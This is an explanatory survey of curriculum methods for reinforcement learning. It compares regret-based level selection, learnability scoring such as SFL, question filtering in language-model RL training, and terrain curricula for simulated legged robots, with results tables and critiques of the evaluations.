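The researchers tested these predictions in three fully visible grid worlds. In one, the cheese is usually in the corner. In another, it is usually on a dish, and the proxy is to reach the dish. In the third, Keys and Chests, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key is useful. The test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that has learned to value keys wastes time collecting them.

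The experiments varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also included 0% and 100%. With domain randomization, students pursued the proxy until the share reached about 10% in the corner and Keys and Chests worlds, and about 1% in the dish world. In the corner world, Robust PLR and ACCEL both produced the intended behavior at 1%, and some versions did so at lower shares. As the theory predicts, these teachers sampled distinguishing levels more often than they occurred in the original distribution, except in some Keys and Chests runs.

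ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three worlds at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, including one in 100,000. But the exact regret came from a program that solved each level, and such a program is rarely available for other tasks. When the researchers estimated regret from the best return so far, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization in Keys and Chests. With only three chests on a level, the student seldom gets a high return by chance, so the estimate misses much of the regret.

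Unlike the theorem's guarantee, the practical methods' success also depended on how common distinguishing levels were. Both methods first had to draw such levels at random, because ACCEL's standard edits in these experiments could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. With edits that could, such as moving the cheese out of the corner, ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralization even if the original distribution contained no distinguishing levels.

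A designer who knows the proxy could add distinguishing levels to domain randomization, since 10% was enough in all three worlds. The regret-based methods are more useful when no one has identified the proxy, but their generator or edits must be able to produce a level that exposes it.

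## Regret estimates that miss the learnable levels, and scoring by success rate (2024–2026)

A regret-based teacher can work well when a program computes the exact regret, but outside small grid worlds it has to rely on estimates. Replay methods score levels by MaxMC, positive value loss or the size of the critic's errors, assuming that a high score marks a level where the student still has a lot to learn. Rutherford and colleagues tested this assumption in 2024 and found that the scores often favored levels the student could already solve. They proposed selecting levels by success rate instead.

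### What the older scores select

The test used JaxNav, a new simulator in which a wheeled robot drives to a goal across a cluttered 11 × 11 meter map. The robot senses the direction of the goal, its own speed, and laser-scanner distances to nearby obstacles. It earns 4 points for reaching the goal, loses 4 for a collision, and gets small rewards for moving closer. Because it controls its speed and turning continuously, it can fail by clipping a corner or by getting lost.

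Rutherford and colleagues ran their best student trained by PLR with MaxMC on random levels and collected 2,500 of them, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0–10% to 90–100%. They then ran the student on the same levels again and compared each level's scores with its success rate.

| Score | Correlation with success rate |
|---|---|
| MaxMC | 0.61 |
| Positive value loss | 0.51 |
| Original PLR score | 0.07 |

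An accurate regret estimate would have a strong negative correlation with success rate, because regret falls as the student succeeds more often. The correlations for MaxMC and positive value loss had the wrong sign. Correlation with success rate is less informative about whether a score tracks learnability, p(1 − p). Learnability rises and then falls as success rate increases, so its own correlation with success rate is about zero in a sample like this one. In plots of individual levels, MaxMC had no relationship with learnability. Positive value loss had a weak one, but it varied so much that many mastered levels scored as high as partly solved ones.

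This test examined one trained network in one simulator. The buffer contents, averaged over training and over three runs per method, provide broader evidence. In the table, SFL is the new method, which selects levels by learnability.

| Levels | Mean learnability | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All random levels that SFL sampled | 0.01 | 69% |
| PLR buffer, positive value loss | 0.01 | 85% |
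| PLR buffer, MaxMC | 0.02 | 84% |
| ACCEL buffer, positive value loss | 0.01 | 94% |
| ACCEL buffer, MaxMC | 0.01 | 97% |
| Levels that SFL selected | 0.22 | 59% |

The highest possible learnability is 0.25. By this measure, the PLR and ACCEL buffers were hardly more informative than a random sample, and even their 50 highest-scoring levels had low learnability. The older scores filtered out levels the student failed, but mostly replaced them with levels it had mastered.

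### How a poor critic favors mastered levels

Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the critic causes the problem. The robot observes only its surroundings, which don't show how hard the rest of the map is, so the critic's predictions of future reward are inaccurate. All three scores depend on those predictions.

An extreme case shows how this could produce the observed pattern. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, there is no discounting, λ = 1, and the critic predicts 0.6 in every state of every level. Positive value loss counts only the successes, each of which exceeds the prediction by 0.4, so its average is 0.4p, where p is the success rate, and it is highest on mastered levels. MaxMC is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 on any level the student has ever solved, whatever its current success rate, and −0.6 on a level it has never solved. The original PLR score is 0.4p + 0.6(1 − p), which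 falls only from 0.6 to 0.4 as p rises from 0 to 1. With an accurate critic, all three scores would be zero on mastered levels.

*No Regrets* did not test whether a better critic would improve the scores, so this remains a hypothesis. The scoring formula probably matters too, because Mead and colleagues' MNA score also relies on the critic but worked far better than MaxMC in small mazes with a key.

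### Sampling for Learnability

Learnability avoids the critic altogether, because computing it requires only a count of successes and failures. Rutherford and colleagues give three reasons for using it in tasks where only success brings a reward:

- The student has a chance p of an episode worth reinforcing, and its success rate can rise by at most 1 − p. The product is a rough measure of expected improvement.
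- In two simple learning problems, Tzannetos and colleagues had derived that choosing the task with the highest p(1 − p) maximizes the expected improvement at each step.
- p(1 − p) is the variance of an outcome that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it measures how inconsistent the student is.

The gradient formula for a single level supports the choice more directly, because it contains the same factor. Inconsistency is the weakest of these reasons, since luck alone can make a student inconsistent, as at the randomly opening gate.

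Their method, Sampling For Learnability (SFL), repeats the following steps, shown here with its default settings:

1. Draw 5,000 random levels and run the current student on each for 2,000 steps without training it.
2. Compute p(1 − p) for each level and keep the 1,000 levels with the highest values.
3. Make 50 training updates. Each uses 256 levels, half drawn uniformly from the 1,000 and half newly generated at random.
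4. Replace the whole buffer by returning to the first step.

The main experiments adjusted these settings. In JaxNav, SFL kept only 100 levels and trained exclusively on them. In Minigrid, it kept 1,000 levels, trained on random levels half the time, and rebuilt the buffer every 100 updates.

Selecting levels this way takes a lot of simulation. In single-agent JaxNav, each round of selection uses 5,000 × 2,000 = 10 million steps, while the 50 updates that follow use about 6.6 million. Yet a run took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for domain randomization and 84 for Robust PLR, because JaxNav runs thousands of copies in parallel on a graphics processor and selection needs no gradient calculations. With a slow simulator, it could more than double training time.

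### Differences on the worst levels

Tests on a few hand-designed levels do not show whether UED makes agents robust to the worst solvable levels. Rutherford and colleagues therefore compared the methods by CVaR, the success rate on each agent's worst levels out of 10,000 random solvable ones.

Testing the selected levels a second time removes a considerable bias. Suppose a student succeeds 95% of the time on every level. In ten attempts at each of 10,000 levels, it will fail three or more times on about 115 of them by chance, so its worst 1% would appear to have a success rate of about 70%. New attempts on those levels would give the correct rate of 95%. Each student has its own set of worst levels, so the measure compares the methods at their weakest points rather than on a shared list of hard levels.

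In single-agent JaxNav, all methods had average success rates between roughly 96% and 99%, but SFL clearly outperformed the other practical methods on the worst levels. It also did better with four robots in the same map, where PLR and ACCEL did not improve on domain randomization. SFL was also the only method to stand out on the worst Minigrid mazes.

Rutherford and colleagues also counted how often pairs of methods solved each of the 10,000 levels. Adding up their counts gives the number of levels on which each method's students succeeded at least 90% of the time, averaged over training runs.

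| Method | JaxNav, one robot | JaxNav, four robots | Minigrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 9,386 | 7,096 | 9,643 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 9,625 | 6,843 | 9,820 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 9,459 | 4,943 | 9,836 |
| SFL | 9,797 | 8,284 | 9,864 |

SFL's advantage is large with four robots and small in Minigrid, where its students reliably solved only 28 more mazes in 10,000 than ACCEL's. CVaR reveals such differences by ignoring the thousands of mazes that every student solves. Whether the differences matter depends on how serious a rare failure is. With one robot, there were 70 levels that SFL's students solved at least 90% of the time and domain randomization's students solved less than 10% of the time, and no levels where the reverse was true.

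The result also depends on how difficult the family of levels is. When the researchers halved the maximum number of walls in Minigrid, all methods performed about equally well, and the robust versions of PLR and ACCEL were slightly ahead on the worst mazes. In JaxNav, SFL kept its advantage because even a sparse map requires precise steering.

The other test was XLand-Minigrid, where the student has to discover each task's rules for how objects interact. SFL outperformed PLR and domain randomization on both average return and the worst tasks, in five runs with the same computing time as PLR. SFL mostly chose tasks with fewer rules than average. The comparison excluded ACCEL because the tasks come from a fixed database and cannot be edited.

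The comparisons were reasonably fair to the older methods, since PLR got 90 tuning runs and ACCEL got 270, compared with 60 for SFL. The researchers also swapped the scores between methods. PLR and ACCEL improved when they used learnability instead of MaxMC, and SFL got worse when it used MaxMC or positive value loss. This is good evidence that the score caused much of the difference. However, SFL still did better than PLR and ACCEL when all three used learnability, so its large fresh samples probably helped too.

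### Why regret needs a solvability check

If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the true regret of a policy with success rate p is 1 − p on a solvable level and 0 on an unsolvable one. Rutherford and colleagues ran SFL in single-agent JaxNav with 1 − p as the score, sampling only solvable levels. This "oracle" score did as well as learnability on both the worst levels and the hand-designed ones, which suggests that regret was a sound criterion and the problem was in how it was estimated.

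However, the same score performed poorly when the sample included unsolvable levels. The student always fails on an unsolvable level, so 1 − p is highest there. If just 5% of 5,000 random levels are unsolvable, 250 levels tie for the highest score, enough to fill a buffer of 100. The student then trains only on levels it can never solve. Learnability needs no solvability check because it is zero at p = 0.

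However, learnability also excludes solvable levels that the student has never solved, which the oracle can still select. This seems to have done little harm in JaxNav, where a score equal to 1 − p on partly solved levels and zero on levels the student always failed did about as well as learnability. That score performed poorly in XLand-Minigrid, where training on tasks the student almost always fails may be less useful.

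Giving every partly solved level the same score beat the older UED methods in both JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid, though by less than learnability did, so much of learnability's gain comes from leaving out levels with success rates of 0% or 100%. The researchers also tried moving the peak of the score in JaxNav. A peak at a success rate of 60% worked best, and one at 99% worked badly.

### Where success rates are not enough

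Like the replay methods, SFL needs a generator that produces useful levels often enough. It also applies only to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure. In a stochastic task, learnability does not separate bad luck from a lack of skill. When the return varies by degree, p is undefined, and Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the returns. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* instead gives each generated level a goal that the student either reaches or misses.

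### Scoring levels by the change in the weights

*PACE* proposes a score that works with any reward. Its method draws a random level, lets the student play it, and makes a provisional update to the policy. The score is the squared size of the resulting change in the weights, divided by the step size α:

S = |θ_new − θ_old|² / α

The program then discards the provisional update, keeps high-scoring levels in a buffer, and replays them in the same way as PLR.

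The justification is a linear approximation. Let J(θ) be the student's expected return on the level. A small change Δθ in the weights raises J by about ∇J · Δθ. If the update is one plain gradient step with learning rate α, then Δθ = α∇J, so ∇J = Δθ/α and the improvement is about |Δθ|²/α. On this reasoning, if training on a level changes the weights a lot, the student has just improved a lot on that level.

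The argument relies on the true gradient, but the student has only an estimate from a few episodes. The expected squared size of a noisy estimate is the squared size of the true gradient plus the variance of the noise. Suppose one level has a true gradient of size 1, another has a true gradient of zero, and the noise on both has a variance of 4. Their average scores are proportional to 5 and 4, although the student can learn from only the first. The randomly opening gate also gets a positive score, because each lucky or unlucky episode changes the weights. PPO departs further from the assumption because it clips its updates and makes several passes over each batch. The score also measures improvement on only one level and does not count any harm to the others.

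PACE nevertheless performed well in experiments. After 30,000 updates in Minigrid, its students solved an average of 83% of attempts at 12 test mazes, compared with 70% for PLR, 65% for both Robust PLR and ACCEL, and 60% for domain randomization. In mazes of 51 × 51 tiles, PACE's students succeeded 72% of the time. In Craftax, their average reward was 31.2. Domain randomization came second with 27.7, ahead of all three replay methods.

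The researchers chose PACE's settings using the same 12 mazes and 20 Craftax levels on which they report the results, so its scores are probably too favorable. They also did not compare PACE with SFL, so it is unclear whether a change in the weights is a better guide than a success rate. For Craftax, *PACE* gives the average of the middle half of its results as 0.694 in one place and 0.750 in another.

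### Questions as levels

Language models that learn to reason by reinforcement learning face the same problem. Each question acts as a level, and the model receives a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which replaces the critic with a comparison between several answers to the same question. As *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the standard deviation is zero, and standard implementations set every advantage in the group to zero.

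If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, eight attempts will be all correct or all wrong with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. The table shows this probability and the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, which is close to √(p(1 − p)) for large groups.

| Success rate | Chance that a group of eight gives no signal | Weight without division, p(1 − p) | Weight with division, √(p(1 − p)) |
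|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 43% | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 43% | 0.09 | 0.30 |

A question with a 50% success rate has about 25 times the weight of one at 1% without division by the standard deviation, but only about 5 times the weight with it. The correction is weaker in a group of eight, because the smallest nonzero standard deviation comes from a single right or wrong answer, and dividing by it multiplies the advantage by about 3, compared with 2 for an even split. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured an average factor of 2.84 on questions that a model was slow to learn and 2.43 on easy ones. Division therefore slightly increased the weight of the hard questions relative to the easy ones whenever the hard questions produced a signal.

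Groups without a signal can still do some harm, because many training programs add a penalty for moving away from the original model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 mathematics problems that a model had answered correctly in all 512 attempts or in none. When the researchers trained on these problems, the advantages vanished and the penalty dominated the updates, much as the entropy bonus does in unsolvable mazes.

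### Filtering after the answers are in

DAPO, a training method from 2025, filters out such groups through dynamic sampling. According to *Selective Rollout* (2026), it discards groups with identical rewards after the model has finished answering, then draws new questions until the batch is full. This keeps the number of useful groups constant, but the model still writes the discarded answers. At a success rate of 10%, dynamic sampling needs an average of 1.8 groups for each one it keeps. At 1%, it needs 13 groups, or about 100 answers.

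*Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) tries to avoid this extra computation by predicting each question's success rate before the model answers, then keeping questions with intermediate predictions. How much it saves depends on the accuracy of the predictions, whereas DAPO's filter uses success rates measured from the model's answers.

The filter also removes faulty questions. In *LongZero* (2026), a model writes questions about long documents and then trains on them. The program keeps a question only if the model has answered it correctly at least once and incorrectly at least once. This kept 13.1% of the questions from one model and 17.7% from another. Questions that the model always failed were often defective, for example because two documents contradicted each other. These are like mazes with a walled-in goal, and the filter removes them without anyone finding the contradiction.

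### Choosing the most learnable questions

DAPO treats all questions with mixed results alike. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) instead ranks mathematics questions, using the idea behind SFL. At each step, the method draws four times as many questions as it needs, has the model answer each one eight times, and trains on those with the highest p(1 − p).

They also prove an upper bound on how much a model can improve in one small step. Under some assumptions, the squared size of the gradient is at most p(1 − p) times a factor that depends on the network. Learning is therefore slow when learnability is low, but it can also be slow when learnability is high. For example, a model that has to guess how a fair coin landed has high learnability but cannot improve. When an algorithm divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, p(1 − p) drops out of the bound.

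The table shows results for models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights. VinePPO is a version of PPO that estimates values from extra answers instead of using a critic. GSM8K contains grade-school problems, MATH contains competition problems, and ORZ57K is a larger mixed collection.

| Algorithm | Training questions | Test accuracy without selection | With selection | Reduction in training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
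| PPO | MATH | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5 times |
| PPO | GSM8K | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9 times |
| VinePPO | MATH | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2 times |
| VinePPO | GSM8K | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3 times |
| GRPO | ORZ57K | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5 times |

The last column compares the number of steps needed to reach the baseline's best accuracy, which leaves out the answers generated to select questions. For PPO on MATH, selection required about four times as many answers per step, so reaching the same accuracy took about 1.6 times as many answers in total. Training with selection was still faster because generating answers took much less time than updating the weights. Each step took 280 seconds instead of 220, so the speed-up was 2.5 times in steps but about 2 times in time. VinePPO already generates hundreds of answers per question, so selection added little computation.

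Selection helped the models learn the training questions faster but did not make them generalize better to new ones. On GSM8K, accuracy reached nearly 95% in training but stayed below 60% in testing, and the ratio of test to training accuracy was the same with and without selection. Keeping a buffer of learnable questions for many steps, as SFL does with levels, led to severe overfitting. A maze generator can always supply new levels, whereas these models trained repeatedly on the same few thousand questions. In another experiment, Foster and colleagues started from a model that had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning. Many questions still had high learnability for this model, but training on them hardly improved it.

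### Evidence for and against filtering in 2026

Some later results favor stricter selection than DAPO's. *ReNCE* (2026) trained only on questions that the model got wrong at least half the time, and this worked better than removing only the groups with identical results. It also permanently dropped questions with a success rate above 80%. Its learning rule differs from GRPO's, so the best cutoff may also differ.

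Other researchers object to discarding the uniform groups. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes RL-ZVP, a method that gets a learning signal from these groups by using the model's uncertainty about each word or word fragment it wrote. If this works reliably, the model could still learn from a question that it answered wrong all eight times. But no change in the model's reasoning can make a defective question solvable.

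A lack of signal also doesn't fully explain why some questions remain hard. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* followed 156 questions through five training runs with groups of eight. Slow-learning questions contributed to an average of 2.14 updates per run, compared with 3.13 for learnable questions and 5.26 for easy ones. All 156 produced a signal in at least one run. Of these, 35 contributed at least as often as the average learnable question but still improved slowly, even though their mixed results gave the model something to learn from.

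*Frontier Learning* (Faro, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of filtering against other uses of the same computation. The models were trained on puzzles from programs with adjustable settings. A level is a combination of settings, such as the number of dice and the number of sides, from which the program can produce any number of problems. Each problem scores 1 − p̂, where p̂ is the share of the model's answers that are correct, or zero if none are correct. This score resembles the regret oracle, with observed successes replacing the solvability check. With eight answers per problem, the average score would be highest at a true success rate of about 26%, because the model often gets all eight answers wrong on harder problems, which then score zero.

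The method replays high-scoring levels, mixes in random ones, and makes small changes to the settings of existing levels, as ACCEL does with mazes. In the main comparison, a model with 4 billion weights learned to calculate dice probabilities. Each method had the same total number of answers, and the table shows average accuracy over four runs.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 23.4% |
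| DAPO-style filtering | 25.4% |
| PLR on a fixed set of levels | 31.2% |
| Uniform sampling from the same fixed set | 31.9% |
| PLR with new random levels | 33.5% |
| PLR with small changes to levels | 62.5% |
| Full method | 71.8% |

Filtering did no better than uniform sampling here once the discarded answers counted toward its budget, though its results varied too much between runs to show that it did harm. PLR with the new score also gained nothing on the fixed set, so ranking the available levels better was not enough. Most of the improvement came from letting the program create slight variations of levels the model was already partly solving. Faro and colleagues found smaller gains in shorter runs on other puzzles, such as 50.9% against 44.7% for the best baseline on an arithmetic game. Their method needs a program that can generate and check new problems, so it cannot extend a fixed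 collection of questions written by people.

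## Do the curricula beat simple baselines in new domains? (2024–2026)

Most comparisons of training curricula use mazes, other grid worlds, a racing game or a two-legged robot in two dimensions. Researchers often developed the methods on these tasks, so the results may not carry over to other tasks. In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tried several of the methods on random physics puzzles. In 2026, a group in Wrocław compared fourteen curricula on simulated four-legged robots.

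### Random physics puzzles

A Kinetix level is a two-dimensional scene made of circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The student controls every motor and thruster and earns a reward of 1 if a green shape touches a blue one. If the green shape touches a red one, the episode ends with a reward of −1. A small extra reward for bringing the green and blue shapes closer together lets the student start learning before its first success. These rules can describe a walking robot, a pinball table or a car that has to jump a gap.

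Matthews and colleagues report that most randomly generated levels are either trivial or unsolvable. Their generator gives every level one green shape, one blue shape and at least one motor or thruster. It then runs a policy that does nothing and discards any level this policy solves. There is no comparable test for unsolvable levels, because ruling out every possible sequence of actions is usually impractical, so they rely on the curriculum to remove those levels.

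The levels come in three sizes. A small level has room for five polygons, two circles and one joint, and a large one has room for twelve polygons, four circles and six joints. In both, four of the polygons are the outer walls. Matthews and colleagues trained students on random levels of each size for 5 billion steps, with five runs per size. They tested the students on 74 hand-made levels, also in three sizes.

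PLR and ACCEL did not significantly outperform domain randomization in preliminary runs on Kinetix's medium and large levels. Both used the MaxMC score, which had favored levels the robot had already mastered in JaxNav, possibly because the robot's limited view made its critic inaccurate. A limited view does not explain the Kinetix results, because the critic there receives the position, speed and physical properties of every object. Its predictions may still have been inaccurate, since the outcome of a physics puzzle can be hard to predict even with complete information.

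SFL, which selects levels by learnability, outperformed domain randomization at every level size. In each round it tested the student on 12,288 random levels for 512 steps each and kept the 1,024 with the highest learnability, p(1 − p). Selection took about 6.3 million steps and the 128 training updates that followed took about 67 million, so selection took far fewer steps relative to training than in JaxNav. Throughout training, learnability stayed low for random levels and high for the selected ones. Turning off the do-nothing filter made little difference to SFL on medium levels, as one would expect, because SFL already leaves out mastered levels.

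Students trained with SFL solved most of the small hand-made levels and some of the medium ones, but on the large ones they improved very slowly and sometimes got worse. Students trained on large levels with domain randomization did worse on the hand-made levels than a random policy.

Matthews and colleagues suspect that large random levels are more often unsolvable, which leaves less useful data. This cannot fully explain SFL's slow progress, because its selected levels had high learnability at every size, and success on random levels rose steadily during training. The large levels that the students could learn from may have had too little in common with the hand-made ones.

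Broad training did help with a few levels that gave a beginner no useful signal. In Car-Ramp, a car must back away from the goal to gain enough speed for a jump, but the extra reward for approaching the goal penalizes this. Students trained on Car-Ramp alone never reached the goal in 1 billion steps. A student trained on random large levels solved it about 5% of the time without any practice on it, which raised the level's learnability from zero to about 0.05. After a little further training on Car-Ramp, that student solved it reliably. Matthews and colleagues stress that this happened on only 2 of the 74 hand-made levels.

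### The terrain curriculum that robot engineers use

In Kinetix, SFL outperforms training on the full random distribution, but a designer could also make the training levels easier, as is common with legged robots. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of simulated robots at once on a grid of terrain squares, each 8 meters wide. Every robot had a terrain type and a difficulty level. A robot that walked past the edge of its square began its next episode on harder terrain.

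Rudin and colleagues found it essential to start on easier terrain, and their curriculum added almost no computation. Versions of it are still used. For example, *TactileStep* (2026) trains a humanoid robot on a grid with ten rows of increasing difficulty.

The curriculum is hand-designed, because an engineer decides in advance what makes terrain harder, but its pace depends on the robot's success, so it is also a simple form of unsupervised environment design. In *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Li and Hutter (2026) object that designing a curriculum by hand takes prior knowledge of the task, and that arranging the levels becomes nearly impossible when many kinds of difficulty interact.

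### Separating an easy start from adaptive selection

Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, compared this curriculum with the main UED methods. They simulated five four-legged robots: Unitree's Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour, Boston Dynamics' Spot, and W01-TEK, built at their university. Each robot had to follow a commanded speed and direction. An episode counted as a success if the robot never fell and finished far enough from its starting point, about one meter for a standard-size robot.

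Eight parameters define the terrain: the slope, the height and width of stairs, the height and size of blocks, the width of gaps, and the height and spacing of bumps. The policy receives no information about the ground ahead, but the critic receives a small height map, so scores that depend on the critic can distinguish one terrain from another.

A single number d sets the difficulty. If θ is a random terrain and θ_flat is flat ground, the terrain at difficulty d is

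θ_d = θ_flat + d(θ − θ_flat)

A terrain with 4 cm steps at full difficulty has 1 cm steps at d = 0.25 and 0.4 cm steps at d = 0.1.

ACCEL starts from easy levels and also selects and edits levels in response to the student, so the usual comparison with domain randomization can't separate the effects of the two. To separate them, Gilewicz and colleagues added two controls that don't depend on the student's performance. DR-easy draws random terrains at d = 0.1 throughout training, using the same generator that produces ACCEL's starting levels. DR-mixed gives each new terrain a random difficulty between 0 and 1.

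They also adapted the hand-designed curriculum, which they call Terrain-CL. It keeps 256 random terrains throughout training and varies only their difficulty, in steps of 0.1. A terrain becomes harder when at least half of the 32 robots on it succeed, and easier when the robots travel on average less than half the commanded distance.

There were fourteen curricula in total, including several variants of ACCEL and PAIRED. Five runs of each curriculum on each of five robots made 350 training runs. Each run lasted 300 million steps for W01-TEK and 1 billion for the other robots.

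The table gives average success rates for two of the robots. The random test uses 2,048 terrains at d = 0.25. The held-out test uses seven kinds of structured terrain, such as regular staircases, trenches and waves, with each kind at four strengths. None of the seven kinds appears in any training set.

| Curriculum | Go1, random | Go1, held-out | Barkour, random | Barkour, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
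| DR | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| DR-easy | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
| DR-mixed | 61.2% | 42.5% | 36.4% | 34.2% |
| Terrain-CL | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% |
| Robust PLR | 45.9% | 38.3% | 33.5% | 37.0% |
| SFL (modified) | 45.1% | 40.5% | 31.1% | 45.2% |
| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% | 54.7% | 38.3% |
| PAIRED | 28.9% | 37.3% | 23.0% | 27.1% |

On Go1's random terrain, ACCEL beats ordinary domain randomization by 19 percentage points. DR-easy beats domain randomization by 27 points without selecting or editing levels as ACCEL does, so an easy start is enough to account for ACCEL's entire advantage on this test.

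DR-easy also does better than DR at full difficulty. On Go1 it succeeds on 13.2% of those terrains, compared with 3.9% for DR, although DR trained on exactly this distribution and DR-easy never trained on anything harder than d = 0.1. The random test may favor DR-easy, because d = 0.25 is closer to its training terrain than to the full-difficulty terrain used by DR, but that can't explain the full-difficulty result. Training on full-difficulty terrain evidently worked poorly for Go1.

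Results on held-out terrain support adaptive methods more strongly. ACCEL beats DR-easy by 6.5 points on Go1 and 10 on Barkour. Some of this lead probably comes from training on harder terrain, which ACCEL's edits can produce but DR-easy's generator cannot. ACCEL's lead over DR-mixed, which also includes harder terrain, is only 2.6 points on Go1 and 4.1 on Barkour.

Comparing Terrain-CL with DR-mixed shows more clearly what adaptation adds, because both cover the same range of difficulties. Adjusting the difficulty to the robot's success adds 1 point on random terrain and 3 on held-out terrain for Go1, and 24 and 9 points for Barkour. The comparison is imperfect because DR-mixed keeps drawing new terrains while Terrain-CL works through a fixed set, but that difference should favor DR-mixed if it favors either.

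Robust PLR and DR draw new levels from the same distribution, so comparing them shows what level selection achieves without an easy start. On random terrain, Robust PLR gains 11 points over DR for Go1 and nearly 13 for Barkour, but brings no significant improvement for the other three robots. Both gains are smaller than those from making the terrain easier.

### Narrow gaps and tall steps

For three of the five robots, the method with the best average on random terrain was not the best on held-out terrain. On Go1, a variant of ACCEL that scores levels by learning progress led on random terrain with 64.0%, but reached only 40.4% on held-out terrain, where Terrain-CL led. Terrain-CL led on random terrain for both Go2 and Barkour, but on held-out terrain ACCEL led for Go2 and SFL for Barkour.

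One reason is that the two tests require different skills. At d = 0.25, a random terrain combines many small obstacles, with upward steps of at most 1.25 cm and blocks of at most 1.5 cm. A held-out terrain usually has one type of large obstacle, with steps and blocks from 2 to 8 cm high. All these lengths scale with the robot's size.

Gilewicz and colleagues also measured the largest obstacle of each type that a robot could pass half the time on otherwise flat ground. The results for three of Barkour's curricula differ by skill.

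| Obstacle | DR-easy | Terrain-CL | SFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap width | 1.5 cm | 1.4 cm | 0 cm |
| Upward step | 3.5 cm | 3.9 cm | 4.4 cm |
| Block height | 3.0 cm | 3.7 cm | 4.0 cm |
| Downhill slope | 11.5° | 19.3° | 18.5° |

SFL produced the best climbers, but its Barkour students could not cross even the narrowest gap. This hurts its performance on random terrain, where nearly every level contains gaps. Lowering d makes the gaps narrower but leaves them 15 cm deep. The six curricula whose Barkour students could cross at least some gaps scored at least 51% on random terrain, and the eight whose students could cross none scored at most 36%.

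Gaps matter much less in the held-out test. Only one of its seven kinds of terrain has trenches, and the narrowest, at 5 cm, is wider than any gap Barkour learned to cross under any curriculum. Success on this test therefore depends mainly on steps, slopes and blocks. This difference could explain why SFL ranked near the bottom on one test and first on the other, though these measurements do not prove that it does.

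Go1's random test also leaves little room to tell several of the curricula apart. Some commands make the robot turn, so even a perfect walker would end up far enough away to succeed in only about 70% of episodes, and these curricula scored between 61% and 64%. DR-easy and Terrain-CL differ by less than 1 point on this test but by 7 points on held-out terrain.

### How the choice of terrain affects the result

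The researchers chose the terrain ranges so that uniform random levels would be neither trivial nor mostly unsolvable for W01-TEK. Most W01-TEK students could cross gaps of more than 5 cm, close to the maximum of 6 cm. No curriculum got Go1 across gaps wider than 2.7 cm, even relative to its size. With widths spread evenly from 0 to 6 cm, about 55% of the full-difficulty levels have gaps wider than 2.7 cm.

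This may explain why an easy start mattered so much less for W01-TEK. Domain randomization already reached 84.5% on its random terrain, and DR-easy raised that to 90.2%. Years earlier, Portelas and colleagues had similarly found that uniform sampling worked well for a robot that could learn most of its tracks. Adjusting the ranges for Go1 or Barkour would probably make ordinary domain randomization work much better, and DR-easy is a crude version of that adjustment.

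Easy terrain did not help the Spot robot. All fourteen curricula scored between 14.1% and 17.9% on random terrain, and DR-easy had the lowest average. A version of PAIRED in which the two agents copy each other did best on Spot's held-out terrain, scoring 23.2% to DR's 9.9%. But a curriculum that works on one robot can fail on another. With the same terrain parameters and learning algorithm, this method succeeded on only 0.2% of random terrains on Go2.

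### Reasons for caution about the ranking

Gilewicz and colleagues counted how often each method was in the "top group", meaning it had the best average or was not significantly below the best. There were 20 top groups, one for each of four terrain tests on each robot. Terrain-CL was in 13 and ACCEL in 11. Ordinary domain randomization and Robust PLR were in none.

These counts are a rough guide at best. In each group, the researchers compared the highest-scoring method with 13 others, making 260 tests in all, and did not correct for multiple testing. Even if all the methods were equally good, about 13 differences would appear significant by chance, and probably more, because every comparison includes whichever method happened to score highest.

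A method can also join the top group because its results vary widely. On W01-TEK's random terrain, PAIRED with two-way copying averaged 70.3%, but its runs varied so much that the test could not distinguish it from the best method, at 91.2%. It therefore joined the top group, while DR-easy, with a consistent 90.2%, did not. The large differences between DR and DR-easy on Go1 and Barkour are much more reliable evidence than the number of top groups each method joined.

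The benchmark's version of SFL also differs from the original. It keeps Robust PLR's buffer and changes only the score. The original draws large samples of new levels, which probably contributed to its success in JaxNav, so the benchmark may underrate SFL.

Learnability may be a poor score for this task. Some training commands set speeds too slow to reach the success distance, so even a perfect walker sometimes fails. If it succeeded 70% of the time, the level's learnability would be 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, close to the maximum of 0.25, even though the walker had already mastered the terrain. The researchers did not test how much this affected the results.

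Under equal training budgets, the methods also differed in how much they simulated and how much they trained the student. Robust PLR, SFL and ACCEL spent a fifth to a quarter of their steps scoring levels without updating the student. PAIRED's budget counted the protagonist's steps but not the antagonist's, so PAIRED simulated twice as many steps in total and took nearly twice as long. It still did worse than Robust PLR on random terrain for four robots, despite the extra simulation.

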